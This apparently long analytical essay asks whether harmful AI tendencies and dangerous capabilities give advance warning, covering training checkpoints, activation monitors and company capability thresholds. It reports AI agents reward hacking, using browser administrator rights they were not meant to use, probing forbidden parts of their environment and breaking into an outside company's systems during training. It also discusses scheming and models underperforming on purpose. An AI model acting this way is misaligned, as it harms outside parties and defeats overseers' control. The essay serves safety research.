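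Responding to warning signs is hard because so many people show them. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. If a trained reviewer spent ten minutes on each, the work would take 200,000 hours a week, or about 5,000 people working full time. An alarm triggered by a rising number of signs in one person's messages would probably flag far fewer people than an alarm triggered by any single message, and it would tend to flag those whose situation was getting worse. But it would miss anyone who gave only one sign.

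The safe state is not obvious either. A plant operator can shut a valve, but a chatbot that ends the conversation may leave a person in distress with nobody to talk to. Bringing in another person avoids that problem, but it reduces privacy and could alarm a family for no reason. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls that let trained staff notify a parent when a teenager appears to be in acute distress, but only if the parent and teenager have linked their accounts.

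## Do harmful tendencies appear suddenly during training?

OpenAI rebuilt its package service in two days, but the research model kept the habits it had learned while training on the old one. If such habits develop gradually during training, a developer can find them before the model causes serious harm.

Each step of training slightly adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, using a batch of examples or scores for the model's own attempts at a task. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals. Thorough tests take time, so developers run them on these checkpoints, and whether a change in behaviour looks sudden depends partly on how far apart the checkpoints are.

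If a harmful tendency takes 300 steps to grow from nothing to full strength and the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, there is a 70 per cent chance that none falls within the change. The tests will then show a harmless model followed by a harmful one. With checkpoints 100 steps apart, three fall within the change and the tests will show the rise.

The spacing also has to allow for the tests themselves. Let *w* be the number of steps between the alarm level and a level the developer will not accept, *c* the interval between checkpoints, and *e* the number of steps that training completes while the tests run. In the worst case the tendency passes the alarm level just after a checkpoint, so the developer hears in time only if

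*c* + *e* ≤ *w*.

If *w* is 300 and the tests take as long as 200 training steps, the checkpoints can be at most 100 steps apart. If training pauses during the tests, *e* is zero and the checkpoints can be up to 300 steps apart.

A small test can also hide the early part of a rise. If the share of harmful answers doubles every 20 steps, it takes about 200 steps to rise from one in 10,000 to one in ten. A test of 400 answers would contain one harmful answer on average only when the share reaches one in 400, about 93 steps into the rise, when nearly half of the warning time has passed. A test of 4,000 answers would reach that point about 66 steps sooner.

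### Jumps that come from the scoring

The best-known dispute about sudden change in language models is about what happens as models get larger. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They concluded that such abilities could not be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. Typically, models did no better than chance up to a certain size and far better beyond it.

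Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring could produce these jumps. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they argued that a test that accepts only a fully correct answer shows a jump, while the probability the model gives to each correct token rises smoothly. The effect is easy to reproduce with a ten-part task, assuming that the model gets each part right independently and the test gives credit only if all ten are right.

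| Chance of getting one part right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The left column rises steadily, but someone who saw only the right column would think the model had learned almost nothing until it suddenly learned the task.

Later work accepts this explanation for some of the jumps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes research that found certain abilities appearing once a model's pre-training loss, its average error in predicting text, fell below a particular value, regardless of the type of score used. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked small models through training with several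 continuous measures, such as average word length and range of vocabulary, and found that they all changed abruptly at the same time.

The reply matters less for safety when the harm is itself all-or-nothing. If breaking into a server takes ten correct steps, an attacker who manages nine does not get in. The right-hand column is then the rate of successful break-ins, which climbs from 3 to 35 per cent as the success rate on each step rises from 70 to 90 per cent. The left-hand column is still useful as a gauge, because an alarm set at 70 per cent on single steps would go off while few complete attacks worked. But this works only if somebody knows which steps the harm requires.

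Tendencies are harder to measure this way than abilities. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has a continuous, calibrated score for how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions. Researchers usually have another model score each answer, then count the answers that fall below a pass mark.

### Misalignment that spreads from narrow training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, sometimes talking about killing people or taking over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause it.

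Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the measured rate of misalignment depended heavily on the questions. It was 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked after seeing the answers, because they found them interesting, and 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. An alarm set at 10 per cent would have gone off only on the first set. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the rate also depends on the judge and its pass mark, and that a low overall rate can hide large changes in particular behaviours.

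Those figures describe a finished model. In a follow-up the same year, Turner and colleagues studied how the effect develops during training. They produced it in much smaller models by training only a tiny added component, and reported a sharp transition from the aligned to the misaligned state. Rao and colleagues explain that the measure behind this finding compares the direction in which the component's weights moved over the five steps before a given point with the direction over the five steps after it, so a sharp turn shows up as a spike. Because the calculation needs the five later steps, it can show when a transition happened but can't give advance warning of one.

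Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, alternating between training on risky and safe financial advice. Misaligned answers rose soon after the risky training began. The internal measure spiked at about step 200 of the first phase but not in later phases, and they concluded that such signals do not consistently match behaviour. They worked mainly with one model and one kind of advice, but a measure that spikes in only one phase would be a poor warning signal.

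Schreiber and Goldstein provide the most detailed timing. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with about 40 steps of 128 examples each, and tested a checkpoint every four or five steps. As a comparison they trained the same models on secure code, and they counted a checkpoint as safe if its answers were not significantly worse than those of its secure twin. Only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both of their runs, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Three more did so in one run. This was the last safe step in each run that went wrong:

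| Model | Last safe step | Share of the coding task learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 12 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87% |

In the first DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the gap between the model and its secure twin stayed near zero until step 8 and then widened sharply. The harmful tendency therefore appeared late and fast, but only after the model had visibly almost finished learning the narrow task. A developer who stopped training when progress on the task levelled off would have avoided most of the misalignment and lost little task performance.

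The timing differs between runs, though. The two Qwen3-235B runs differed only in their random starting point, yet one was safe until step 24 and the other until step 12. A developer who learned the safe stopping point from the first run would have stopped the second 12 steps too late. Schreiber and Goldstein also identified the last safe checkpoint after seeing the whole run, while a developer has only the checkpoints so far during training.

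Other researchers have found the effect more often in smaller models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports it in every model and subject area tested, with rates from 17 to 35 per cent. The choice of data and the definition of misalignment probably explain part of the difference.

### Does an internal signal move before behaviour does?

OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for an earlier signal inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a tool that breaks a model's activations into about two million patterns, and compared these patterns before and after harmful fine-tuning. One pattern distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. They named it the "toxic persona" because it responds to speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original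 GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in misaligned models improved their behaviour.

They then trained separate copies of the model on data sets that mixed good and bad answers in different proportions:

| Training data | Share of bad answers at which the internal pattern rose | Share at which tests detected misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 5% | 75% |
| Health advice | 5% | 25% |

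With 5 per cent bad data, the behavioural tests still found no misbehaviour. This is good evidence that the pattern is more sensitive than the tests to the amount of bad data, but it does not show that the pattern rises earlier in training. Each mixture had its own training run, measured at the end, and the model trained on 5 per cent bad data never went on to misbehave in the tests.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured when misalignment appeared within single training runs. They used four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights and tracked seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each trait, they found the direction in the original model's activations that separates prompts expressing the trait from prompts contradicting it. Every ten steps of fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral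 prompts and recorded how far the activations had moved along each direction. A statistical model used these seven measurements to predict the rate of misaligned answers, and the monitor raised an alarm if the predicted rate passed 6 per cent.

The monitor, calibrated on four data sets and tested on three others, missed only four of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged five of 251 safe ones. But in the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed 6 per cent four times, at the same checkpoint 16 times, and afterwards four times. The average lead was 0.4 steps and the median was zero.

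One likely reason is that Nghiem and colleagues fitted the monitor to predict the current checkpoint's misalignment rate. A developer who wanted earlier notice could set the monitor's limit below 6 per cent and accept more false alarms. All five false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous, which suggests that the activations sometimes change before the behaviour does.

The monitor also depends heavily on its calibration. Without recalibration, this version missed every dangerous checkpoint on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Recalibrating it with data from that model reduced the misses to 16 per cent. Those results come from training only a small added set of weights. When all the weights were trained, the activations finished moving within the first ten steps, before the second checkpoint, and the monitor missed about 22 per cent of dangerous checkpoints.

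A developer can find the directions to monitor before a training run begins. Nghiem and colleagues took their seven directions from the original model, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also extracts its persona direction before any misaligned model exists. But the developer still needs examples of runs that went wrong to know which readings are dangerous.

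### Longer warnings in very small models

The longest advance warnings come from research on grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and then, often thousands of steps later, abruptly learns the rule behind them. Its score on the training examples is already perfect by then, so tracking it does not reveal the change.

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, proposes a measure of how much the order of training matters. From the same starting weights, the software trains once on batch A and then batch B, and once on B and then A. The measure is the difference between the two resulting sets of weights, scaled by the size of the updates. The loss landscape is the surface that gives the model's error for every possible setting of its weights. If this surface is nearly flat around the starting point, the order makes no difference.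 A rise in the measure means the surface has become curved.

Xu declared a warning when the measure passed both ten times its starting value and a fixed floor of 20. This rule came from Xu's earlier work on arithmetic, so it was not fitted to the new tasks. On a language-command task, 12 of 13 runs grokked. The warning came before grokking in 11 of them, and the other gave no detectable warning. On a bracket-matching task, the warning came before grokking in all 15 runs that grokked. Xu also found that suppressing some of the weight movements linked to the measure delayed or prevented grokking.

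In the slowest runs, the warning came with 90 to 97 per cent of the training before the change still remaining. That leaves plenty of time to respond, but the warning gives only a very rough idea of when the change will happen. The change arrives at 10 to about 33 times the warning step, so a warning at step 3,000 would point to a change somewhere between step 30,000 and step 100,000.

Xu's formula for the command task, lead = 0.149 × (grokking step)^1.18, cannot narrow the estimate of the lead during a run because it needs the grokking step as an input. It also fails for long runs. At 115,000 steps, roughly the slowest run in the study, it gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, which is longer than the run.

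Other measures are less reliable early signs of grokking. *ILDR* (2026) reports that the overall size of the weights usually changes during or after the transition to grokking. Xu measured how far training moves the weights in a single direction, which changed before grokking in the bracket and arithmetic tasks but after it in the command task. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) argues that no earlier measure both preceded grokking under controlled intervention and predicted it with known accuracy and a stable limit. It proposes a new measure.

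Xu's models had between 150,000 and 1.5 million weights. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion, about 450,000 times as many as the largest of them. Grokking is the appearance of a useful skill in a network trained on a single task, and nobody has shown that the same measures change before a harmful tendency appears in a large language model.

### Reward hacking as a precursor

In reinforcement learning, some models get the reward without doing the task as intended, for example by copying a hidden answer. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is easier to notice than a general change of character, so it could be an early warning sign of worse behaviour.

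Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on coding problems. It scored zero on their main misalignment test, but it showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight, and the toxic persona pattern was more active. In November 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that when a model learned to hack its coding tasks, other misbehaviour rose sharply at about the same point in training. If the two rise together, a developer who detects hacking can infer that other misbehaviour is emerging but has little time to prevent it, so the developer needs advance warning of the hacking itself.

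A reward hack can take hold quickly because training reinforces whatever earned the reward. While only one attempt in 1,000 uses the hack, few updates strengthen it, but more do as it becomes more common. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) built biases into the scoring and dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which the reward had diverged from a clean score without the bias and the shortcut had become common among the best-scoring answers. Onset varied widely between types of bias. This method requires a clean score, which was available in the experiment but generally won't be in real training, because developers who had one would use it as the reward.

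*SimHack* (2026) tries to forecast the onset of a harmful tendency before training begins by simulating how the planned recipe would affect the model's behaviour. Its data cover 33 recipes and more than 19 million attempts, and took about 9,000 hours of GPU time to collect. The median error was 11.3 per cent, or about 226 steps for a forecast of step 2,000, and half the forecasts missed by more. Given that forecast, a developer could save and test checkpoints more often from, say, step 1,500.

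The forecasts also helped the researchers choose safer training recipes. In later training runs, changes based on *SimHack*'s forecasts delayed hacking by 96.6 per cent, nearly doubling the number of steps before it appeared, and the models did their tasks better. Presenting easy tasks before hard ones made hacking worse, and more attempts per task made it appear sooner. Of the early-warning methods here, this one has the strongest evidence of working in advance, because the researchers made a prediction, acted on it and then ran the training. It covers only hacking that the researchers could detect.

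A rise of this sort occurred in a real system during the training behind the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an agent that had to set a social media post's update time to a particular value but had no control for doing so. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had administrator rights, and used them to change the time. Training rewarded this, as it did in similar cases. OpenAI later charted how often the model probed parts of its environment that it was not supposed to touch, and found that the rate rose over part of one of the training runs that contributed to the research model.

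OpenAI made the chart after the incident, using detection it had improved in hindsight. It already had the transcripts in May and June, but nobody was using them to track the rise. In reinforcement learning, the model produces new transcripts at every step, so a developer can track a rise like this continuously without waiting for a checkpoint.

### Can a checkpoint serve as a trip?

Training has a better safe state than a refinery because a developer can stop a run and reload an earlier checkpoint, whereas BP could not have returned its tower to its condition before the crew began pumping. If checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart and the tests take another 200 steps, the developer loses at most about 1,200 steps of computing.

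A harmful tendency in a model that only answers test questions has not hurt anyone yet, so a monitor only needs to catch it before the model's first chance to do harm, which is often its release. The monitor built by Nghiem and colleagues mostly reacted at the same checkpoint as the behaviour, which is early enough by this standard. Even if a monitor reacted one checkpoint late, developers would only have to repeat some training. Pausing at checkpoints is therefore a workable safeguard for models fine-tuned on fixed examples without access to tools.

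Checkpoint testing does not work for a model that can act while it trains. OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during training in May, and a checkpoint test cannot undo what an agent has already done to somebody else's server. Such runs need a sandbox that agents cannot escape and a monitor that stops individual actions.

A checkpoint can also pass the tests and still have the harmful tendency. Schreiber and Goldstein used hostile prompts to test the models whose training they had stopped early. DeepSeek-V3.1 held up as well as its secure counterpart, but Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned version. A cautious developer would therefore go back to a checkpoint before the last one that passed, and test it with both hostile and neutral prompts.

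Retraining the model on good data takes less compute than going back to an earlier checkpoint, but its apparent success can be misleading. Wang and colleagues removed almost all measured misalignment from GPT-4o with 35 training steps of four examples each. Rao and colleagues saw a similarly quick recovery in their Qwen model, but most of it disappeared once they made the good answers the same length as the bad ones, so the recovery was largely an effect of longer answers. Going back to an earlier checkpoint avoids this doubt if the developer also changes whatever caused the tendency, since the same data will probably produce it again.

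Stopping a run also requires finding every copy of the model. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that all work with the research model's family had shut down, but on 29 July it found another checkpoint from that family still running with little traffic. It also stopped the training and use of derivative models, because a model trained on another's output can acquire its tendencies.

OpenAI now plans limits for reinforcement learning runs that depend on how severe the behaviour is. The most serious cases call for immediate containment, others for a correction during training, and the rest for a change before the next run. OpenAI says the boundary is difficult to draw during training because some shortcuts are what a developer wants from a capable agent. In the insecure-code experiments, stopping early lost an average of 7 per cent of the skill being taught. The loss may be much larger for a model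 that improves by exploring its surroundings, and its developer will have to decide whether to stop while test scores are still rising.

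## Do dangerous capabilities give notice between one model and the next?

A developer who stops a training run early will usually train a stronger model later, and that model may have capabilities that none of its predecessors had. The interval between models is normally weeks or months, much longer than the PocketOS deletion or the break-in at Hugging Face took, and large developers rely on that interval. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies, most of which name capability thresholds that the company checks against test results.

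### Alarm limits for abilities

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to a plant's nested limits. It defines Critical Capability Levels, each of which is the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route. DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each level, based on test scores, expert judgement and other evidence. The gap between the two is the safety buffer. An alert means a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

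The scheme depends on precursor capabilities, which are lesser abilities that a model develops on the way to a dangerous one. For instance, a model might learn to exploit known software flaws before it can find unknown ones. When Google DeepMind (2024) launched the framework, it promised to test for these precursors often enough to get warning before a model reached a critical level.

The April 2026 version also adds Tracked Capability Levels, which mark abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes them but criticises the framework for still relying on the company's own judgement.

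That judgement matters most after an alert. If DeepMind decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the test was too easy, but a company that moves the threshold after every alert is ignoring its warnings, as the Texas City crews did when they routinely filled the tower past the alarm.

DeepMind may also wait until a model has reached the level to choose the specific safeguards, so the response time can include designing them. It requires the full assessment before a model's first external release, but the research model that did most of the damage in July was never meant for release.

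OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability: High, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, which could open new ones. High capabilities require safeguards before release, and Critical ones also require them during development. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the 2025 text did not yet specify the responses to Critical capabilities. OpenAI was still rewriting the document in August 2026, with models already at or near the Critical level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that each model must pass before moving from research to internal use, and again before release.

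Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists revised thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The research threshold now concerns AI-assisted work doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy kept thresholds as warnings but dropped the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about the risk. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes a list of Nathan Calvin's criticisms of the company that includes this change.

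### How wide must the buffer be?

Under its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic aimed for a safety buffer of sixfold growth in effective computing power, which counts both the computing used in training and the savings from better algorithms. It was to test a model each time this quantity had grown fourfold, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

In the worst case, a model sits just below the alert threshold at one test, and the next test comes after effective computing power has grown fourfold. Of the sixfold buffer, a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 then remains. If effective computing power grew tenfold a year (an invented rate), the fourfold growth would take about seven months, and Anthropic would have had about two more months to finish testing and stop before the remaining buffer ran out.

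The same condition applied to the shopping agent, whose alarm had to leave a margin larger than its largest purchase. Here the step is the gain in ability from one tested model to the next. A developer that keeps training while it builds safeguards needs a margin wide enough for several of these gains.

The danger comes from a model's abilities, not from computing power itself, so the sixfold buffer works only if dangerous abilities appear after a roughly known increase in computing power beyond the alert.

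### When the precursor comes late, or not at all

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe three cases. In the case that developers plan for, a precursor appears well before the dangerous ability and a test finds it in time. In another, the gap is shorter than the interval between tests. In the worst, the precursor and the danger arrive together. With a test every three months and invented gaps, the cases look like this:

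| Gap between precursor and danger | Chance that a test falls in the gap | Notice before the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Certain | At least 9 months |
| 2 months | 67% | 2 months at most |
| None | None | None |

In the middle row, monthly tests would detect the precursor every time, though with as little as one month's notice. No testing schedule helps in the bottom row. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that this case could arise when a single cause produces both abilities.

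One such cause is better scaffolding, which needs no new training. Scaffolding is the software and tools around a model that help it carry out a task. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of buffer overflows, a common type of flaw. Researchers on a project called Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, and it exploited 71 per cent in a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The first test would not have triggered an alert set at 50 per cent, although anyone who built the right tools could already have used the model to pass that level.

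A test score therefore gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart argue that no current method can establish an upper bound, even for a model that isn't underperforming on purpose. DeepMind tries to narrow the gap between measured and actual ability by testing models with scaffolding and extra computing power, but tools keep improving after the test.

How much it matters that a dangerous capability is discovered late depends on who would do the harm. If the concern is criminal misuse, a developer who finds the danger after training can still decline to release the model, provided nobody steals the weights. But Barnett and Thiergart warn that training and internal use alone may be enough for a model to cause a catastrophe through its own actions.

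### Skills that a dangerous ability cannot do without

A developer would get more reliable warning from precursors that a model cannot skip. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) propose mapping these precursors. They borrow from the event trees used in nuclear safety, which break an accident into the events that lead to it. They define a precursory capability as a skill that the dangerous act requires. To empty a vault by picking its lock, for example, a thief must know how locks work, and before that must be able to see or feel the vault and hold the tools.

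The worked example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The map begins with the system's ability to reason about itself. A little further on, the system can reason that others have power over it, and then that they might obstruct its goals if they discovered them. Later it can lie about its abilities, and at the far end it can do all this under strong oversight without anyone noticing. Some of these abilities depend on earlier ones, since a system cannot reason about evading oversight unless it can reason that someone oversees it.

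Mapping the skills that a dangerous ability requires addresses the case in which danger arrives without its precursor, because the ability cannot come before a skill that is truly indispensable. But the two can still arrive together. Suppose an attack needs five skills and today's model has three. The developer gets a warning if the next model gains one of the missing skills, but none if it gains both, even though the map was correct. The early skills are not much use as alarms either, because every current model already has them and would set off the alarm.

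A capability described as indispensable is also usually indispensable for only one route. The thief could bribe a guard instead. In July, OpenAI's agents likewise broke into an outside system before they regained administrator control of the package service. A map of precursors can therefore miss capabilities needed for routes it doesn't list.

Even so, a map makes a vague threshold measurable. For the ten-step break-in in the last section, the success rate on single steps gave much earlier notice than the rate of complete attacks. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, wants standards bodies to agree on these skills, which he calls "penultimate redlines", so that every company tests for the same ones. He also observes that OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, did not cover scheming, which testers found signs of in a model a year later. Buffers on the dangers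 the framework did list would have given no notice of it.

### Warnings that came true

In several cases, a company warned that a threshold was near and then declared that a model had reached it, or treated a model as though it had.

In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In July it released ChatGPT agent and treated it as having High capability in biology. Also in February, Anthropic saw a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger safeguards, and in May it released Claude Opus 4 with them. Both companies described these decisions as precautions, because neither had established that its model had reached the relevant capability threshold.

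The 2026 cases went faster. *OpenAI signals imminent Cybersecurity High threshold as GPT-5.2-Codex transforms defensive security* (2026), from the minor security site HackerNoob.tips, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 23 January that the company would soon reach High in cyber security. GPT-5.3-Codex followed on 5 February. On 7 August OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, its next large model, and on 1 September it named Astra the first model at that level.

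| Company and danger | Warning | Threshold declared, or treated as reached | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology (High) | 25 February 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 142 |
| Anthropic, biology | 24 February 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 87 |
| OpenAI, cyber (High) | 23 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 13 |
| OpenAI, cyber (Critical) | 7 August 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 25 |
| Anthropic, AI research | By 8 November 2026 | 10 November 2026 | At least 2 |

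Only DeepMind uses formal alert thresholds. In 2025 it announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the one for cyber attacks, though it judged that the model had not reached the critical level. In the table, which gives the dates of company announcements, warnings do come before thresholds, but the number of days between them doesn't always measure advance notice. The 2025 warnings gave real advance notice because they concerned future models. The August warning was about Astra, which already existed, so the 25 days measure how long OpenAI took to find out what Astra could do.

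A better measure of the pace is the time from High to Critical in cyber security, which was 208 days, or about seven months. Under the definition in force, a model at Critical can, without human guidance, either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or plan and carry out new attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Seven months is enough time to start building new safeguards, though perhaps not to finish them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the stronger safeguards that the designation required.

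The July attack on Hugging Face fell within those seven months and harmed an outside company about seven weeks before OpenAI declared any model Critical. OpenAI says Astra was not involved. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was involved, was rated High. Either the threshold for Critical was above the level at which models begin to cause harm, or a model involved had crossed it without anyone declaring so. The outside experts quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) leaned towards the second explanation.

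Safety experts and OpenAI also disagreed about what the lower limit required, and this kind of dispute uses up response time. When GPT-5.3-Codex was classed as High in February, the experts said that OpenAI had failed to add the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its own framework demanded. OpenAI answered that those safeguards applied only when high cyber ability was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that the model had not shown such autonomy. Five months later, as Fortune notes, the agents in the July incident reportedly worked on their own for days.

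Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares two filings for Anthropic's stock market listing. In the earlier one, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI research. In the later one, of 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A document published the day before had concluded, with some uncertainty, that Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

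So Anthropic raised the alarm based on a forecast. That makes sense for a threshold about the speed of progress, because speed can only be measured after the fact. DeepMind's equivalent level gives a late warning for this reason, since a model reaches it only once it "has been used to accelerate AI development" substantially. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says Anthropic admitted that it had not always noticed such accelerations right away and might miss the next one.

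### Seven months is not long to build a safeguard

On 19 February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways to get around its chemical and biological weapons classifiers that was at least as good as all the outsiders in its bug bounty combined. It finished on 6 October, nearly three months ahead of its target, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. This well-run safeguard project took 229 days, three weeks longer than OpenAI's models took to go from High to Critical. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because it involves two different companies and two different dangers.

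Security work is no faster. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI restructured its internal research systems, adding layers of isolation and cutting whole clusters off from the internet. OpenAI described the result on 18 November, about four months after the attack. In the meantime, an agent had got onto the internet again. DeepMind recommends much stronger security for a model that could fully automate a team of AI researchers than it does at its other levels, and says the whole industry would have to adopt it.

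Legislation takes years. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but after a postponement reported in the *National Law Review* in July 2026, its duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027 at the earliest, 40 months later. Some of the Act's deadlines are shorter. Pistillo and Stix point out that a developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model has high-impact capabilities, or once the developer knows it will. They consider even that too late, and want developers to report precursors to government AI safety institutes as soon as tests reveal them. Otherwise, the public starts responding long after the developer does.

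A margin of seven months would have been about three weeks too short for the classifier project, even if work had started on the day of the alert, and far too short for legislation. But developers can lengthen the margin because, unlike the refinery operator, they control the speed of the process. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI put its largest training run on hold in August. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports that Anthropic later slowed its new models by six weeks, until January, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress. Six weeks is less than a fifth of the time the classifier project took.

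Faster progress also shortens the notice that a fixed buffer gives. Suppose, for illustration, that the danger lies two doublings beyond the alert, where a doubling means that models can complete tasks twice as long. At eight months per doubling the notice is 16 months, and at four months it is eight. Progress has accelerated in practice. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in May 2026, reported that the institute had shortened its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks and that two models had then exceeded the new trend. DeepMind's framework lets the company test more often or move the alert threshold further from the danger when progress quickens, which works as long as somebody notices the change in time.

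### Why a steady index can hide leaps

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. The best score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, close to the trend of the preceding years. Scores on some individual tests jumped during part of that period. When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July, and Astra scored 63 per cent in September on the comparable version of the test.

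Overall progress can be steady even when scores on individual tests jump suddenly. Suppose that each month a different one of 40 tests jumps from 0 to 100. The average rises by 2.5 points every month, although no single test improves gradually. Epoch's method is more elaborate than an average, but it smooths out jumps in the same way. If one of the 40 tests measured a dangerous ability, the average would not help predict when that score would jump.

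If scores on a test rose as they did on ARC-AGI-3, a developer with an alert at 10 per cent and a critical level at 25 per cent would reach both at once and get no early warning, unless somebody had tested a model that scored in between.

In November 2026 OpenAI published an even smoother gauge. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explains in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the company tracks its progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, with a single number. Log-perplexity is the average surprise at each next token of a text the model has not seen, and lower is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the number converts into the typical probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

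| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI's models could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major advances in cyber security and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

The middle column rises by a few points at a time, while the abilities beside it change dramatically. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which value. He expects more transformative ones in the range of the bottom row, but doesn't know what they will be and adds that OpenAI may not be testing for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of sudden leaps for two decades, also said that no one had predicted which abilities would fall where on the scale,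 in a reply quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

So the gauge gives a good reading, but nobody knows what reading would mark danger. It also misses some gains in capability. Mowshowitz notes that it hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model could do far more. The gains came from training after pre-training and from models that reason at length before they answer, and OpenAI concedes that reasoning does not lower perplexity. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that part of the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but he mentions that changes in how the models split text into tokens may have had an effect.

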